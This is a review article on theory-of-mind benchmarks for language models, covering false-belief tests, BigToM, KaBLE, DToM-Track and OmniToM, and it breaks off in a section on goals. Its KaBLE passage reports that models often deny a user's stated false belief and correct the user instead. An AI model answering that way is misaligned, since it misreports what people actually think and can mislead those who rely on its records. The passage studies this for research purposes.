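# Theory of Mind Benchmarks for Language Models: Reasoning About One Agent's Beliefs, Goals, Preferences, Constraints and Rationality

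## What these benchmarks test and how they are built

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what people do by attributing to them mental states such as beliefs and desires. People use it all day without noticing. An article in OECS, a cognitive science encyclopedia, gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. The onlooker can't see this desire or belief, but infers both to make sense of the search.

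Since the late 2010s, researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with scored answers) to find out whether AI models can reason about other minds. Most of the models are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to answer in words. Many of the benchmarks concern a single agent, meaning anything that acts towards goals, such as a person in a story or an animated cube. The questions are about what the agent believes, wants and prefers, what constrains it, and how sensibly it acts.

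### From a chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself ...". They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour. Leslie (1994) described theory of mind as the ability to predict, explain and interpret what agents do in terms of mental states. Prediction makes this ability testable because a prediction can be marked right or wrong, while an attributed mental state is hard to check.

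Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videos of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. The bananas were hanging from the ceiling, outside the bars, outside with a box in the way, or outside with a box full of cement blocks in the way. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each video, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room so that he could not cue her. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

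Premack and Woodruff preferred to think that Sarah understood that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They could rule out simple object matching because every object appeared in every scene. But Sarah had climbed on things and reached for things all her life, so she may have been completing a familiar sequence. Or she may have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done, without considering what he knew. Tests for machines have the same problem, because there is more than one way to reach the right answer.

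Commentators on the paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, also noted that correctly predicting what an agent will do doesn't show that the observer considered her beliefs. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, illustrate this with a piece of chocolate in a basket. An observer can predict that someone looking for food will try the basket simply because the chocolate is there. False belief became the standard test because when the agent is wrong about where the chocolate is, her beliefs and the facts lead to different predictions. Ignorance is not enough, since an agent with no idea where the chocolate is might look anywhere.

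Wimmer and Perner turned this reasoning into an experiment for children in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified it in 1985 so that autistic children could take it too. Their version is the Sally–Anne task:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket.
2. Sally leaves the room.
3. While she is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to a box.
4. Sally comes back.
5. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

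The right answer is the basket, but a child who goes by where the marble really is will say the box. The experimenter also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the start. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), these questions confirm that a child who answers correctly about Sally followed the story and wasn't just lucky. Children tend to pass from about age four, while younger ones consistently name the place where the object really is.

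A machine version also needs true-belief controls, which are matched stories in which Sally knows the facts, for instance because she stays and watches Anne move the marble. The right answer is then the box. Without these controls, a model that always named the first location would get a perfect score while ignoring Sally.

Bloom and German thought psychologists should stop treating the false-belief task as *the* test of theory of mind, and their reasons apply fairly well to machines. First, passing also takes other abilities. The child has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that "where will she look" does not mean "where should she look". Three-year-olds also fail a version with no false belief in it, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. Second, theory of mind includes abilities that the task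 does not test. Two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf name it and point to it more often if their parent was out of the room when it was put there, which suggests that they keep some track of what the parent knows. A failure may therefore mean little, though Bloom and German added that a success would be "big news" if it came from a two-year-old or a chimpanzee. Current language models routinely pass the classic version, so the dispute about them is over how much a pass shows.

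### Five notions in one kitchen

False belief is only one part of what the single-agent benchmarks cover. Take a woman, Nadia, who has just made coffee. She walks into the kitchen, passes a carton of oat milk on the table, steps round the open dishwasher and opens the fridge. There is no milk in it, because her flatmate finished it that morning. Explaining this small failure takes five notions:

- A belief is what an agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly: Nadia thinks there is milk in the fridge.
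- A goal is the state of affairs an agent is trying to bring about on this occasion: Nadia is after milk for this cup of coffee.
- A preference is an agent's lasting ranking of options, which explains which goal it adopts when it has a choice: Nadia likes cow's milk better than oat milk.
- A constraint is anything outside the agent's wishes that makes an action impossible or more costly: the dishwasher door blocks the straight path.
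- Rationality is the degree to which an agent picks actions that serve its goals well, given its beliefs and the costs: Nadia goes round the door by the short way and does not tour the flat first.

We need Nadia's belief to explain why she opens a fridge with no milk in it, and her preference to explain the oat milk. Rationality differs from the other four because it connects them to what she does. If she moved at random, her movements would be no evidence of what she wanted or thought.

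An onlooker has the harder task of inferring beliefs, preferences and constraints from someone's actions, and usually several combinations fit. If Nadia doesn't take the oat milk, she may dislike it, she may not have seen the carton, or it may be off limits because it belongs to her flatmate. Since one action can't distinguish between these explanations, a test question normally has to hold something fixed. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this explicitly. In one item, Elizabeth is about to open a fridge, and the model is asked whether, if she has been trying to get a bottle of wine, she is more likely to think there is one inside or to think there isn't. Here the model is given the goal and must infer the belief, while in other items it is given a belief and must infer the goal.

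Psychologists' lists of mental states are rather different from these five. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) organises its survey around a framework with seven entries: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts and non-literal communication. Benchmark builders have studied beliefs the most. The framework reasonably omits constraints and rationality, since neither is a mental state. Those two came into machine testing from research on what infants expect of things that move by themselves.

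### One agent or several

The single-agent and multi-agent categories can overlap. *SOMI-TOM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares twenty benchmarks and classes five as single-agent, fourteen as multi-agent and one as both. According to the paper, single-agent benchmarks have covered beliefs, goals, preferences, constraints and rationality, while multi-agent benchmarks often build on the Sally–Anne task and test false beliefs and higher-order beliefs (beliefs about beliefs).

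Chen and colleagues describe the "order" of a question as the number of mental states one has to attribute to answer it. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" is second-order. The Hi-ToM benchmark includes questions up to the fourth order.

Classifying benchmarks by the number of characters in a scene leads to some odd results. Fan and colleagues' table lists ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories modelled on the Sally–Anne test, as multi-agent. But predicting where Sally will look doesn't require reasoning about Anne's mental state, because Anne's only role is to move the marble. Triangle COPA, which consists of written descriptions of geometric shapes behaving like people, is single-agent in their text but multi-agent in their table.

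Sorting by question works better than sorting by the number of characters in the story. A question belongs to the single-agent case if it concerns one agent's mental states or actions, as seen by an outside observer. ToMi's first-order questions therefore count as single-agent and its second-order questions do not, even though both are about the same stories. Under ToMi's proposed metric, a story counts as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly, so a model could score badly while getting all the first-order questions right.

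The words "seen from outside" also exclude most of the questions in SoMi-ToM, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues. It uses recordings of three AI-controlled characters who work together, or pretend to, in the video game Minecraft. In 1,050 of its 1,225 questions, the model has to take the role of one character and say what materials or tools it or a teammate currently has. This is closer to tracking supplies during a task than to interpreting a stranger's behavior. The remaining 175 questions come with a video of the finished task. Some of them ask what a given character was trying to craft, which is an ordinary single-agent question even though the scene has several characters.

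### Three formats

The most common format for language models is a short story followed by a question. A program generated ToMi's stories from templates, in rather stilted English with random distracting sentences added. For BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues had a language model fill in causal templates. These templates allow questions about the same agent that require different inferences: from what the agent saw to what it believes or will do, and from what it did to what it believes. People wrote the 183 items of Adv-CSFB by hand. ToMBench, a broad set of tests in Chinese and English, was also written from scratch, because older items might already be in a model's training data.

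Stories are easy to produce, and any language model can be tested on them. Their weakness, arguably, is that the writer has already picked out the relevant details, so the model doesn't have to. When a six-sentence story mentions that Sally left the room, the reader can be fairly sure that her absence matters.

MMToM-QA has 134 videos, made in a household simulator, of a person looking for everyday objects. The videos show 36 actions on average, and each comes with a text describing the scene and the actions. Jin and colleagues wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about them, half on beliefs and half on goals. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass in plain view on a kitchen table and leaves it there. She then opens and closes a cabinet and moves on, perhaps toward more cabinets or the microwave. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. The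 question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The better answer is the cupcake, and to choose it with confidence, a model has to combine the fact that she passed the glass with the contents of the microwave.

Each question has two options, so blind guessing scores 50 per cent. Neither option is certain, but one is much more likely than the other. A model can also fail because it perceives the video poorly, whether or not it understands Emily. Jin and colleagues therefore run the test with video and text together, with text alone and with video alone. Another advantage of using a simulator is that it records the person's actual goal and beliefs, so the answers do not depend on anyone's interpretation of the video.

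The remaining format borrows from research on infants, who cannot answer questions. Psychologists show a baby a scene until it is familiar, change something, and measure how long the baby looks. They take longer looking as a sign that the change went against what the baby expected. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) adapted this design for machines, using 3D animations. Each trial has two phases. In the familiarisation phase, the model receives one or more videos of a particular agent, such as a cone that goes to one of two objects and not the other. In the test phase, it receives one more video of the same cone, perhaps with the objects swapped. The cone goes to the object it chose before, wherever that now is, in the "expected" version of this video, and to the other object in the "surprising" version.

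The model's output is a number for how surprising the test video is. One way to produce it, which Shu and colleagues used for their own two models, is to predict the agent's path and measure how far the actual path departs from it. Scoring relies only on the order of the ratings. For a group of test videos that share the same familiarisation,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N_+ N_-}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}(r_i^+ > r_j^-)$$

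where $r_i^+$ are the ratings of the $N_+$ surprising videos, $r_j^-$ are the ratings of the $N_-$ expected ones, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the surprising video gets the higher rating and 0 otherwise. Random ratings would again score about one half. AGENT has 3,360 trials, of which 960 (480 matched pairs) are for testing. The training trials contain expected behaviour only, so a model gets no examples there of what a surprising video looks like.

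This format has no wording for a model to exploit. It does require the model to track moving objects, but Shu and colleagues removed that requirement in their main results by giving their models the true positions of everything in the scene. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), from the same year, is similar but uses simpler maze-like scenes. It adds actions that are a means to something else, such as making an object reachable before fetching it.

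The table lists the main benchmarks up to 2025 that are relevant to the single-agent case, including borderline ones. The sizes come from Fan and colleagues' comparison, and their units vary by row.

| Benchmark | Year | Notions tested | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle COPA | 2016 | Social interaction | Story with question | 100 |
| ToMi | 2019 | First- and second-order beliefs | Story with question | 400 |
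| AGENT | 2021 | Preferences, efficient action, hidden constraints, trade-offs of cost and reward | Infant-style video | 960 |
| BIB | 2021 | Preferences, rational action, constraints | Infant-style video | 5,000 |
| BigToM | 2023 | Beliefs | Story with question | 5,000 |
| Adv-CSFB | 2023 | False beliefs | Story with question | 183 |
| MMToM-QA | 2024 | Beliefs, goals | Video and text, two options | 600 |
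| ToMBench | 2024 | Beliefs, knowledge, desires, intentions, emotions, non-literal communication | Story with question | 5,330 |
| SoMi-ToM | 2025 | States, goals, behaviour | Images, video and text, three options | 1,225 |

In this list, the concept a benchmark tests is closely tied to its format. The tests of belief are mostly stories, while the tests of preference, constraint and rational action use wordless animations. Jin and colleagues observed that the commonly used text benchmarks left out goals. So a model that does well on belief and poorly on preference may have trouble reasoning about preferences, or it may only be better at processing text than animation.

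## Beliefs: what someone takes to be true

People act on false beliefs just as they act on true ones. Nadia would have opened the fridge in the same way if there had been milk in it. Benchmark builders have mostly tested reasoning about beliefs with stories in which someone is wrong about where an object is or what a container holds. Since 2023 they have also asked models to infer what someone believed from what she did, to acknowledge a user's mistaken belief, and to recall what someone thought before she changed her mind.

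### Seeing, knowing and believing

Knowing differs from believing because nobody can know something false. Nadia can believe that there is milk in the fridge, but she can't know it, since there isn't any. Linguists call "know" a factive verb for this reason. But a true belief isn't always knowledge. Suppose her flatmate had finished the milk and then replaced it with a fresh carton. Nadia would have decent reasons for her belief, but she would be right only by luck. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) traces this point to the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that even a justified true belief may fail to be knowledge. Test stories rarely include such cases. In most of them, a character knows something if she saw it happen or heard about it from someone she trusts.

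Ignorance is having no belief either way. A visitor who has never opened Nadia's fridge has no belief about the milk. Nadia already had a belief about the fridge, and she kept it because she was ignorant of what her flatmate had done that morning. In most false-belief stories, someone similarly forms a correct belief and then doesn't learn that the world has changed.

Perceptual access is what an agent was in a position to see or hear, including what other people told her. It is the usual evidence for what she knows, and a story can establish it in one sentence ("Sally leaves the room"). But Nadia may have walked past the oat milk without noticing it, and people don't always believe what they hear. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish percepts, knowledge and beliefs, with separate children's tests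 for each. The percept tests require a child to adopt someone else's viewpoint, the knowledge tests require her to understand, among other things, that people learn about things by seeing them, and the belief tests require her to predict mistakes about what a container holds, where an object is or what a thing is.

Separating perception from belief helps to locate a model's errors. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Jung and colleagues in which models could identify what a character had perceived but struggled to infer what she would believe as a result.

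### From templates to Kosinski's forty tasks

Early machine tests of belief retold the story of Sally and Anne with new names, rooms and vegetables. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) showed that a handful of rules could correctly answer every question in one such set of stories, ToM-bAbi, without using any information about the characters. To predict where someone would look, the rules checked only whether the word "exited" came after the sentence that placed the object. If it did, the answer was the last location before the final exit. Otherwise, it was the last location in the story.

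Their replacement, ToMi, uses one random generator for every type of story and shuffles the order in which people leave, return and move things. Each story comes with six questions: where the object is, where it was at first, where each of two characters will look, and where each believes the other will look. The old rules answered all six correctly in only 36.5 per cent of the stories, and the neural networks of the time did so in 44 to 67 per cent.

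The three networks had most of their trouble with false beliefs. They answered 85 to 96 per cent of the first-order questions correctly when a character's belief matched the facts. When it didn't, two of them scored below 13 per cent and the best scored 55 per cent. They had apparently learned to track the object but had learned little about who had seen it move.

Unlike earlier models, large language models did not have to be trained on the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested eleven of them, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, on forty new tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021. The models' training data dated from before September of that year, so it is unlikely to have included the stories.

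Half of the tasks involve unexpected contents. Sam finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of "popcorn", which checks whether the model has followed the story. In the second, Sam calls a friend to say she has just found a bag full of something, and the correct word is "chocolate".

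The other half involve an unexpected transfer, as in the Sally–Anne task. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John then comes home wanting to play with the cat.

Every task combines the false-belief story with three true-belief controls, each of which takes away something that the mistake depends on.

| Version | The bag of popcorn | Sam will report | The cat in the basket | John will look in |
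|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam only reads the label, "chocolate" | Chocolate | John is away when Mark moves the cat | The basket |
| Agent sees | Sam looks inside before reading the label | Popcorn | John is there when Mark moves the cat | The box |
| Agent hears | A cousin tells Sam what is inside, and she believes it | Popcorn | Mark calls John and tells him, and John believes it | The box |
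| Nothing to miss | The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | Mark takes the cat out and puts it back | The basket |

Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate, or the basket and the box, in all four versions. This made eight scenarios with two sentences to complete in each, and a model solved a task only if it completed all sixteen correctly. A model that always repeated the label, or always expected people to be wrong, would solve no tasks. A model that chose at random between the two relevant words would solve about one in 65,000.

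The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks (90 per cent of those about contents and 60 per cent of those about transfers). GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent, and the smaller and older models solved none. The controls lowered the weaker models' scores most. GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90 per cent of the stories in their original form, 60 per cent after Kosinski revised them on his reviewers' advice, and 20 per cent after he added the controls. The last drop shows that it had often predicted a false belief where there was no reason for one. GPT-4's score fell from 95 to 75 per cent over the same two changes.

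Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which states that the bag is full of popcorn, the model predicted that Sam would say it contained popcorn. The probability of chocolate rose as the misleading label was introduced, and it reached near certainty after the sentence stating that Sam did not look inside. The prediction should change this way if it depends on what Sam has and hasn't seen.

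GPT-4's 75 per cent matches the average for six-year-olds in a meta-analysis of 178 studies. If anything, the comparison understates GPT-4's performance, because studies of children don't usually require sixteen right answers for one mark. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) made a more direct comparison, with 1,907 people, and found that GPT-4 models performed at or above the human level on false beliefs.

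Both results are now dated, and the debate since then has largely been about small changes to the test stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts one example, in which Ullman used a transparent bag and GPT-3.5 answered wrongly. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, handle changed stories better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) discusses two cases that its models could not solve, and attributes both failures to the need to picture the scene.

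### BigToM: reasoning forwards and backwards

Kosinski's tasks state all the causes of the belief, such as the label, the closed bag and the trip to school. In life, an observer often sees only what someone does and has to infer the belief from that. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built BigToM to test both inferences, from causes to beliefs and from actions back to beliefs, in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023).

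Gandhi and colleagues began with a small causal model in which an agent's perceptions shape her beliefs, and her beliefs and desires together produce her actions. Their template has a slot for each of these four variables, plus one for an event that changes the world. GPT-4 filled in the slots for 200 situations, with one sentence per slot. The researchers then combined the sentences into 25 versions of each situation, or 5,000 items in all.

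In one of these situations, Noor, a barista, wants to make a latte for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk and believes it contains oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk.

The easiest question is what Noor believes, before the swap, is in the pitcher she has just filled. All the models could answer it. The six main versions are about what happens after the swap.

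| Type of question | What the story adds | What the model must say | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief, true | Noor sees the swap | What Noor believes is in the pitcher | Almond milk |
| Forward belief, false | Noor does not see the swap | What Noor believes is in the pitcher | Oat milk |
| Forward action, true | Noor sees the swap | What Noor will do | Open the fridge again and reach for oat milk |
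| Forward action, false | Noor does not see the swap | What Noor will do | Make the latte with the milk in the pitcher |
| Backward belief, true | Noor opens the fridge again and reaches for oat milk | What Noor believes is in the pitcher | Almond milk |
| Backward belief, false | Noor makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher | What Noor believes is in the pitcher | Oat milk |

The true-belief versions are the controls, and Gandhi and colleagues counted a false-belief answer as correct only if the model also got the matching control right. In another control, a musician starts playing while Noor makes the latte, and nobody touches the milk. Gandhi and colleagues also asked the questions with and without the sentence that states Noor's initial belief, to see whether models simply repeat it.

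A forward-belief question requires one inference, from what Noor saw to what she thinks. A forward-action question also requires the model to combine that inferred belief with her desire. If Noor sees the swap, for example, she goes back to the fridge only because she wants oat milk. With no worked example in the prompt and no statement of the initial belief, GPT-4 got both versions right for 97 per cent of the forward-belief pairs and 79 per cent of the forward-action pairs. It got both right for 40 per cent of the backward-belief pairs. Most of the other models scored far below chance on those pairs, so they were consistently picking the wrong belief.

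People found the backward questions hard too, with 82 per cent right on the true-belief versions and 72 per cent on the false-belief ones. When reasoning forwards, the story supplies the cause and the effect more or less follows. When reasoning backwards, the story no longer mentions whether Noor saw the swap, so the reader has two unknowns, what she saw and what she believes, and only one action to go on. In symbols, with $b$ for the belief, $a$ for the action, $d$ for the desire and $p$ for the percept, the reader needs

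$$P(b \mid a, d) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b, d)\,\sum_{p} P(b \mid p)\,P(p)$$

The first factor on the right is how well a belief would explain the action. The sum is how likely Noor was to have that belief in the first place, given what she may or may not have seen.

We can use invented numbers to see why this leaves room for doubt. Suppose Noor would go back to the fridge nine times in ten if she thought the pitcher held almond milk, and one time in twenty if she thought it held oat milk, perhaps because she needed more. If there was an even chance that she saw the swap, her trip to the fridge makes it about 95 per cent likely that she believes the milk is almond. But she was attending to another task at the time. If that cuts the chance that she saw the swap to one in ten, the odds that she believes the milk is almond are only two to one after the same trip. Gandhi and colleagues similarly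 attribute the human errors to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the agent had learned of the change.

GPT-4's errors have a pattern that this uncertainty doesn't explain. Without the sentence about Noor's initial belief, it got 86 per cent of the true-belief versions and 53 per cent of the false-belief versions right. With the sentence, it got 62 and 77 per cent right. It got both versions right in 40 per cent of pairs either way. A reader could already infer what the sentence states from Noor filling the pitcher herself, yet including it made the model more likely to answer that the agent still believed the same thing, whatever she had just done.

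Adding one solved example to the prompt raised GPT-4's score to 98 per cent or more on the forward-action pairs, but only to about 50 per cent on the backward ones. When the example included written-out reasoning, the backward score rose to 58 per cent, or 65 per cent with the initial belief stated. Gandhi and colleagues warn that the gain from written-out reasoning may not mean much, because a model can answer most of the items by copying the pattern of reasoning.

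GPT-4 also wrote the test that it then took, which looks circular. Gandhi and colleagues replied that writing each step of a story is easier than inferring a missing step. They also had Claude 2 write a second set of items, on which GPT-4 scored about the same as before and better than Claude 2. By their count, about 3 per cent of the stories contain common-sense errors, too few to explain the drop from 97 to 40 per cent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the drop may be smaller in its successors.

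### When the user holds the false belief

BigToM's backward questions are hard because the belief isn't stated. In KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), the speaker states the belief, and many models still get it wrong. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues) gives the example of a user who says he believes that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis, then asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

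In *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, Dolan (2025) reports that the researchers built the test from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, medicine and mathematics. Half were facts from reputable sources, and half were facts with a key detail changed to make them false. The researchers put each sentence into thirteen tasks, for 13,000 questions in all, and tested 24 models on them. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the results in November 2025.

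GPT-4o confirmed 98.2 per cent of users' true beliefs and 64.4 per cent of their false ones. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, confirmed over 90 per cent of true beliefs but only 14.4 per cent of false ones. Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 94.2 per cent of false beliefs, but only 63.6 per cent when the user asked "Do I really believe" the claim. KaBLE accepts both "yes" and "undeterminable" for that wording, so almost the only wrong answer is "no". According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 per cent for older models.

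The models were mostly correcting the user. When asked whether someone believes that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, a model may reply that he doesn't, because the claim is false. The researchers suspect the cause is training that prioritizes factual accuracy and helpfulness. This seems plausible, since a user who states a falsehood usually wants to be corrected. James Zou, the senior author, drew the stronger conclusion that language models lack a good mental model of their users.

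KaBLE's own results count against that conclusion. Given the same false claims, the newer models acknowledged the belief 95 per cent of the time when it was attributed to "James" or "Mary", but only 62.6 per cent of the time when it was attributed to "I". A model that could not represent false beliefs should fail in both cases. The gap better fits a habit of correcting the user, which would not affect answers about James or Mary because they are not in the conversation.

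Nguyen and Salim tested the habit directly in August 2026. They asked ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) the KaBLE question about first-person belief in eighteen phrasings, from "I suppose" to "I seriously doubt". They then added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the claim was false.

| How the user put it | No instruction | Must fact-check | May fact-check | Must not fact-check |
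|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

One added instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. The models' written reasoning fits with this. In a sample that another model sorted by strategy, 43 per cent of the chains of reasoning consisted mainly of checking whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those chains led to the right answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the rest.

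Models usually did worse when the user's claim was false, but with the phrasing "I seriously doubt that", they did worse when the claim was true (54.4 per cent right) than when it was false (69.1). Someone who doubts a true claim is mistaken, just like someone who believes a false one, and in both cases the models tended to deny that the user held the mistaken attitude. This also suggests that the models were correcting the user instead of reporting what the user thought. The five largest models scored at least 73 per cent on false claims when the user was no more than 80 per cent confident, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was 100 per cent confident.

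Nguyen and Salim also looked inside the models for the mechanism behind this habit. When a claim was false, all ten models gave it more attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Reducing this attention raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on false claims from 59 to 71 per cent and barely affected its ability to judge whether the claims were true. It had little or no effect in the other nine models, so the mechanism is still mostly unknown.

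A habit of correcting false claims is therefore the better explanation for most of the errors, but that doesn't show that the models are good at attributing beliefs. Even when fact-checking was forbidden, they went wrong on about one false claim in five, and on nearly two in five after "I vaguely remember". More importantly, the right answer is always "yes", and a model can find it by matching the question to the statement. KaBLE's first-person task is so simple that failing it suggests interference from something else, and passing it is only weak evidence that a model can attribute beliefs.

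The habit can still do harm. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* (2025), recommends that a system register what the speaker thinks before checking whether it is true. A doctor's note-taking assistant needs to record that a patient believes he has cancer, whether or not he has it.

Other KaBLE tasks concern knowledge. A user who claims to know something false doesn't know it, because only true things can be known. Dolan reports that models rarely pointed out this contradiction, and instead either began verifying the claim or simply rejected it. KaBLE doesn't score this because it doesn't define a right answer for false claims to knowledge.

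The models did better on true statements when the user said "I know" (92.1 per cent) than when the user used no such phrase (85.7 per cent). Suzgun and colleagues see this as over-reliance on linguistic cues. That seems a little harsh, because a listener who understood the verb would also take "I know" as a sign that the statement is true.

### What someone used to think

Once Nadia opens the fridge and finds no milk, she stops believing there is milk in it. To explain her morning, we need both her old and new beliefs in the right order. She opened the fridge because she believed there was milk, and she is now putting on her shoes to go to the shop because she believes there is none. Most false-belief stories end before the agent finds out the truth, so they don't test for both beliefs.

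Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, built a benchmark called DToM-Track to fill this gap. A language model plays both speakers in a conversation, following a plan that sets the turn at which one speaker's belief will change. Before each remark, the speaker writes down a thought that the other speaker can't see. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings. At turn 4, Alex learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The model being tested then has to say what Alex believed before, what Alex believes now and when that belief changed, choosing from four options each time.

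Six models averaged 63.9 per cent on questions about the current state of mind and 27.7 per cent on questions about the earlier one, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

| Model | Current state | Earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 27.6 |
| Mistral Large | 65.7 | 40.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 64.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0 | 15.6 |

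The two smallest models did worse than guessing on the earlier state, presumably because they often chose the new belief, which is one of the four options in the question about Alex. But the models did often recognise that a change had happened, and placed it correctly 67.5 per cent of the time. The wording may have helped them, because the speakers signal a change of mind with words such as "Actually" or "Wait".

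Nguyen and colleagues compare the result to recency bias and interference in human memory, where new information gets in the way of old. The comparison is limited because a person listening to Alex has to remember what was said earlier, while a model has the whole conversation in its input. When the model gets the old belief wrong, it is either failing to pick out the right passage or answering a question about the past as if it were about the present, rather than forgetting in the ordinary sense.

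The result is limited because nobody gave the same questions to people and only a fifth of the benchmark tests beliefs. The rest covers intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. All six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Nguyen and colleagues stress that the gap persists in larger models, but it shrinks from 46 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 30 in Llama 3.3 70B. Current frontier models may have closed much of it.

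### Writing out every belief

A model can answer a question about one belief correctly while being wrong about others in the same story. Bawatneh and colleagues designed OmniToM to expose such errors. They took 895 stories from ToMBench and asked models to list the facts of each story, then what each character believes about those facts and about the other characters' beliefs. For example, if Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is out of the room, the list should include Bob's belief that the ball is in the box.

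They score a list by comparing it with a reference list. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's entries that match something in the reference, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reference that the model's entries cover. The score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A model with 70 per cent precision and 55 per cent recall, for example, would score about 62. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 37.2. All the models were better at listing the facts of a story than at listing how each character interpreted them.

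In a second stage, the models no longer had to find the beliefs themselves. Bawatneh and colleagues gave them ready-made lists and asked them to label each belief in seven ways, such as whether it was true and how the character came to believe it. The best overall accuracy was 86 per cent. One of the weakest labels was knowledge access, which records whether a piece of information is private, shared or public, with accuracy between 56 and 75 per cent.

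The score for listing beliefs is only a rough measure. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 72.9 when Bawatneh and colleagues compared them with human ones for 21 stories. GPT-5 judges which entries match. Replacing it with Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with people less often, raised scores by 14 to 19 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

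Some disagreements are also about what to include. In a story where Xiao Hong wants her colleague Xiao Li's bigger office, one list lost credit for not mentioning that they are colleagues. A model can therefore score 62 without being wrong about 38 per cent of what people think.

Listing beliefs and answering questions also turned out to be rather different skills. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing but last of nine models on ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories. Bawatneh and colleagues also found more serious mismatches in the other direction, where a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while she was away. Differences in wording or level of detail can't explain that, because it is the mistake false-belief questions are designed to catch.

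## Goals: inferring what someone is trying to do

Nadia's belief that there is milk in the fridge doesn't fully explain why she opened it. A visitor who drinks his coffee black may believe the same thing and leave the fridge shut. Nadia also has a goal that the visitor lacks, which is to get milk for this cup of coffee.

A goal is separate from the actions that serve it. If the fridge has no milk, Nadia can go to the shop or ask a neighbour, and her goal stays the same. A goal is also separate from a preference, which tends to last longer. Nadia prefers cow's milk to oat milk all year round, but she only tries to get milk when she has made coffee. Goals can change in minutes. In a story from the benchmark *CoMMET* (2026), a boy's mother thinks he wants a red race car, but he has just seen a blue robot and changed his mind.

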